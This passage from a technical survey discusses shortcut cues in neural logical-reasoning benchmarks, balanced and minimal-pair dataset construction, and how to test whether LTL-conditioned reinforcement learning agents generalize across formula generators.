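Zhang and colleagues removed this cue from problems with up to 80 rules by discarding problems until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. At depth 6, the accuracy of BERT trained on the original data fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent on the balanced problems, so it had been using the cue. Training BERT on balanced data raised its accuracy on answers-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. Most of the gap remained, so the number of rules was not the only cue.

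Discarding examples requires much more sampling when cues combine. If a share p of the problems with some feature are provable, and p is above one half, a balanced set can keep only a fraction 2(1 − p) of those problems, so the researcher has to sample at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many.

| Feature of the problem | Provable | Problems to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
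| 15 facts, and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and exactly 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

The average counts each fact as a rule of length one. Each added feature makes the answer more predictable and leaves fewer exceptions to keep. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can identify and remove all such features, because there is no limit to how many one could define and combine.

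### Balancing by construction

Their estimate of the effort required assumes that the researcher samples at random and then throws examples away. Building the examples in matched groups avoids much of that effort. Evans, Saxton and colleagues had already done this for pairs of formulas in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018). The network must decide whether the first formula entails the second, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is.

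With naive sampling, simple cues gave away many answers. For example, "and" was the outermost operator of the first formula in 35 per cent of the pairs with entailment and 20 per cent of those without. Evans and colleagues therefore searched for groups of four formulas that make two entailments and two non-entailments:

- p entails "p or q".
- "Not p and not q" entails "not q".
- p does not entail "not q".
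- "Not p and not q" does not entail "p or q".

Each formula appears once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. This balances every property of a single formula across the two answers, including properties nobody has thought of, so a network that uses only one formula in each pair can't beat chance.

Relations between the two formulas can still provide cues. The second formula introduced 1.25 new variables on average when the entailment held and 1.60 when it didn't. A baseline that received only an average of each formula's symbols, without their order, reached 57.1 per cent on the easier test set. The Transformer scored 56.8 per cent, which is no evidence that it used the formulas' structure. A network built along the syntax tree reached 77.8 per cent, and one that also evaluated both formulas under many random assignments reached 98.6 per cent.

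The minimal-pair test for agents balances layouts in the same way, by pairing each one with both formulas.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) made matched pairs from Zhang and colleagues' problems. They edited each rules-first problem slightly to reverse its answer while keeping features such as the number of rules nearly the same. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019.

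Better data did not always help. On answers-first problems of familiar size and depth, the pairs raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points if the network also trained on written-out reasoning steps, but made no clear difference otherwise. On problems that were both larger and deeper than in training, they added 7.8 points with or without those steps. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) reports that training on written-out steps also helps a Transformer transfer between differently sampled logic formulas with the same number of variables. An LTL agent's network normally trains on a reward alone, without such steps.

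### New symbols, new combinations and internal representations

More recent work on LTL has focused on the symbols in formulas. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) applies a Transformer to Hahn and colleagues' task and random formulas. The network processes one copy of the formula for each proposition, marking that proposition as the current one and replacing the others with a placeholder. All copies share the same weights, so the network can accept propositions that were absent from training. Işık and Li prove that renaming the propositions in a formula changes only their names in the answer. Their network also outperformed GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, at writing traces.

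With this guarantee, a minimal pair that differs only by exchanging letters would provide no more evidence than a single formula. For example, "(not b) until a" is "(not a) until b" with the letters exchanged, so a network of this kind that solves one must solve the other. The guarantee doesn't cover operators, so pairs that differ in an operator would still be informative.

The closest recent evidence on new combinations of operators comes from operations on strings of bits. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes networks trained on chains of operations with one pair left out. Accuracy on chains from training was always between 88 and 94 per cent. On four of the omitted pairs it ranged from 28.2 to 73.2 per cent, so accuracy on familiar chains did not predict whether a network could handle a new combination.

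Even a correct answer to a new problem may come from invalid reasoning. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) checks both the answers and the reasoning of language models on problems about time. Two mid-sized models often gave the right answer without valid reasoning. At the highest difficulty, only 20.5 per cent of one model's answers and 29.5 per cent of the other's were correct and supported by valid reasoning.

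Vompa and Tammet could read the role of each symbol, such as being the conclusion of a rule, from every layer of their networks once they had corrected for rotations between layers. But they had supplied those roles as part of the input, so this shows that the networks preserved the information, not that they used it to reason. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) mentions the common criticism that such readings reveal correlations instead of causes.

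Similarly, in *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025), a Transformer turned vectors representing signal temporal logic formulas back into formulas. These were very similar in meaning to the originals and often simpler in form, so the vectors evidently contained much of the meaning. A policy that received the vectors could still act without using that meaning.

### Encoders trained in a world with one state

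Some LTL agents get part of their training without an environment. Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrained LTL2Action's encoder in a world called LTLBootcamp, which has a single state and one action for each proposition. Choosing an action makes that proposition true and all others false for one step. Progression then rewrites the formula, and the network learns to satisfy it in as few steps as possible.

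For "(not a) until (b and eventually c)", the best choices are b and then c. During pretraining, only a single layer maps the encoder's output to an action, so the encoder has to do most of the processing. Vaezipoor and colleagues then moved the encoder into LetterWorld or ZoneEnv and trained it further along with a new policy.

Pretraining made the agents learn faster but hardly changed their final scores. On familiar avoidance tasks, the total reward was 0.97 with pretraining and 0.98 without. The largest difference was on tasks with three sequences, where pretraining raised the total reward from 0.57 to 0.64.

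The faster learning shows that the encoder had acquired something useful beyond the one-state world. It doesn't show that the encoder had learned all of the formula's meaning. In LTLBootcamp, a network never has to pass a hazard on the way to a goal. It must learn not to choose a, but it can do so by always choosing the next goal. Because no letter occurs twice in an avoidance task, the next goal is never a hazard elsewhere in the formula. An encoder could therefore drop the identity of every hazard and still earn the maximum reward. In LetterWorld, the agent needs that information to plan its route, and further training would have to restore it. (This follows from the rules of the two worlds. Vaezipoor and colleagues did not test it.)

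The pretraining formulas also came from the generator for the final task, so the networks transferred to a new world but not to a new source of formulas.

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) presents RAD-embeddings, a system that represents a task as one or more automata that the agent must satisfy together. The pretraining generator starts with a chain of reach-avoid steps, redirects some transitions at random and simplifies the result. A symbol can advance one automaton and lead to failure in another, so the network sometimes has to compare goals with hazards even in a one-state world.

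They then froze the encoder and trained the rest of the agent. In LetterWorld, this agent satisfied over 95 per cent of tasks from the pretraining generator, while agents without pretraining barely learned. Since the encoder could no longer adapt, its vectors must already have contained enough information for these tasks. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method whose vectors provably allow an optimal policy, though the policy still has to learn to use them.

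In one experiment, the policy trained only on single-stage tasks, up to five at a time, and then satisfied 90 per cent of tasks from the full generator. This is less surprising given that the frozen encoder had already trained on longer tasks. The code also updates each automaton as the agent advances, so a policy that handles the current stage can often complete the rest.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also compared the vectors. Merging two automata into one equivalent automaton changed the vector only slightly, as it should if the vector represents meaning. But advancing an automaton by one step also changed the vector only slightly, even though the remaining task is different. Similar vectors are therefore not good evidence that two tasks have the same meaning.

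### How to run a cross-generator test on agents

The same study has the closest thing to a cross-generator test on agents. Agents trained on the automaton generator satisfied all of LTL2Action's partially-ordered tasks, matching an LTL agent trained on that family, and outperformed the LTL agent on the avoidance tasks. But they received the tasks as automata, so their success doesn't show that a network can read unfamiliar formulas. The comparison also doesn't show how the LTL agent would do on tasks from the automaton generator.

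Researchers cannot avoid the problem by finding a neutral generator either. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99 per cent of uniformly sampled problems would have the maximum number of statements and rules, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that any distribution over automata favours some tasks over similar ones. A better approach is to use two generators with different biases.

Both generators should be able to produce every formula in the test, so that neither agent meets an operator or shape for the first time. Suppose each samples pairs of one-stage avoidance sequences. In 2 per cent of formulas from generator A, and half of those from generator B, the goal of one sequence is a hazard in the other, as in

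((not a) until b) and ((not c) until a).

The next-step reader, which heads for the nearest open goal, succeeds on half of these conflicts and on all the other formulas. It would score 99 per cent on A and 75 per cent on B. The experimenter would train several agents on each generator and test all of them on both, in the same layouts. If agents trained on B scored 99 per cent on B, harder navigation could not explain the lower score of agents trained on A.

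The test would not suit DeepLTL, because its symbolic code resolves the conflict before the network receives any input. A cross-generator test also cannot detect reliance on a regularity that both generators share. The position reader would pass this test, because both generators put "not" on the left of every "until".

Supervised results can't replace this experiment because the tasks differ. Hahn and colleagues' network wrote a complete trace from the original formula, while an LTL2Action agent chooses one move at a time and receives a shorter formula as it makes progress. A network that fails to write a complete trace for seven combined patterns might still choose each next step correctly.

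Success without an environment can be just as misleading, because it can overstate how well an agent would do. A network that writes a trace for "(not a) until b" can simply leave a out, but an agent may find an a on the shortest path to b. The agent also has to learn by trial and error that reading the formula helps, and some agents on the harder conveyor belts never did.
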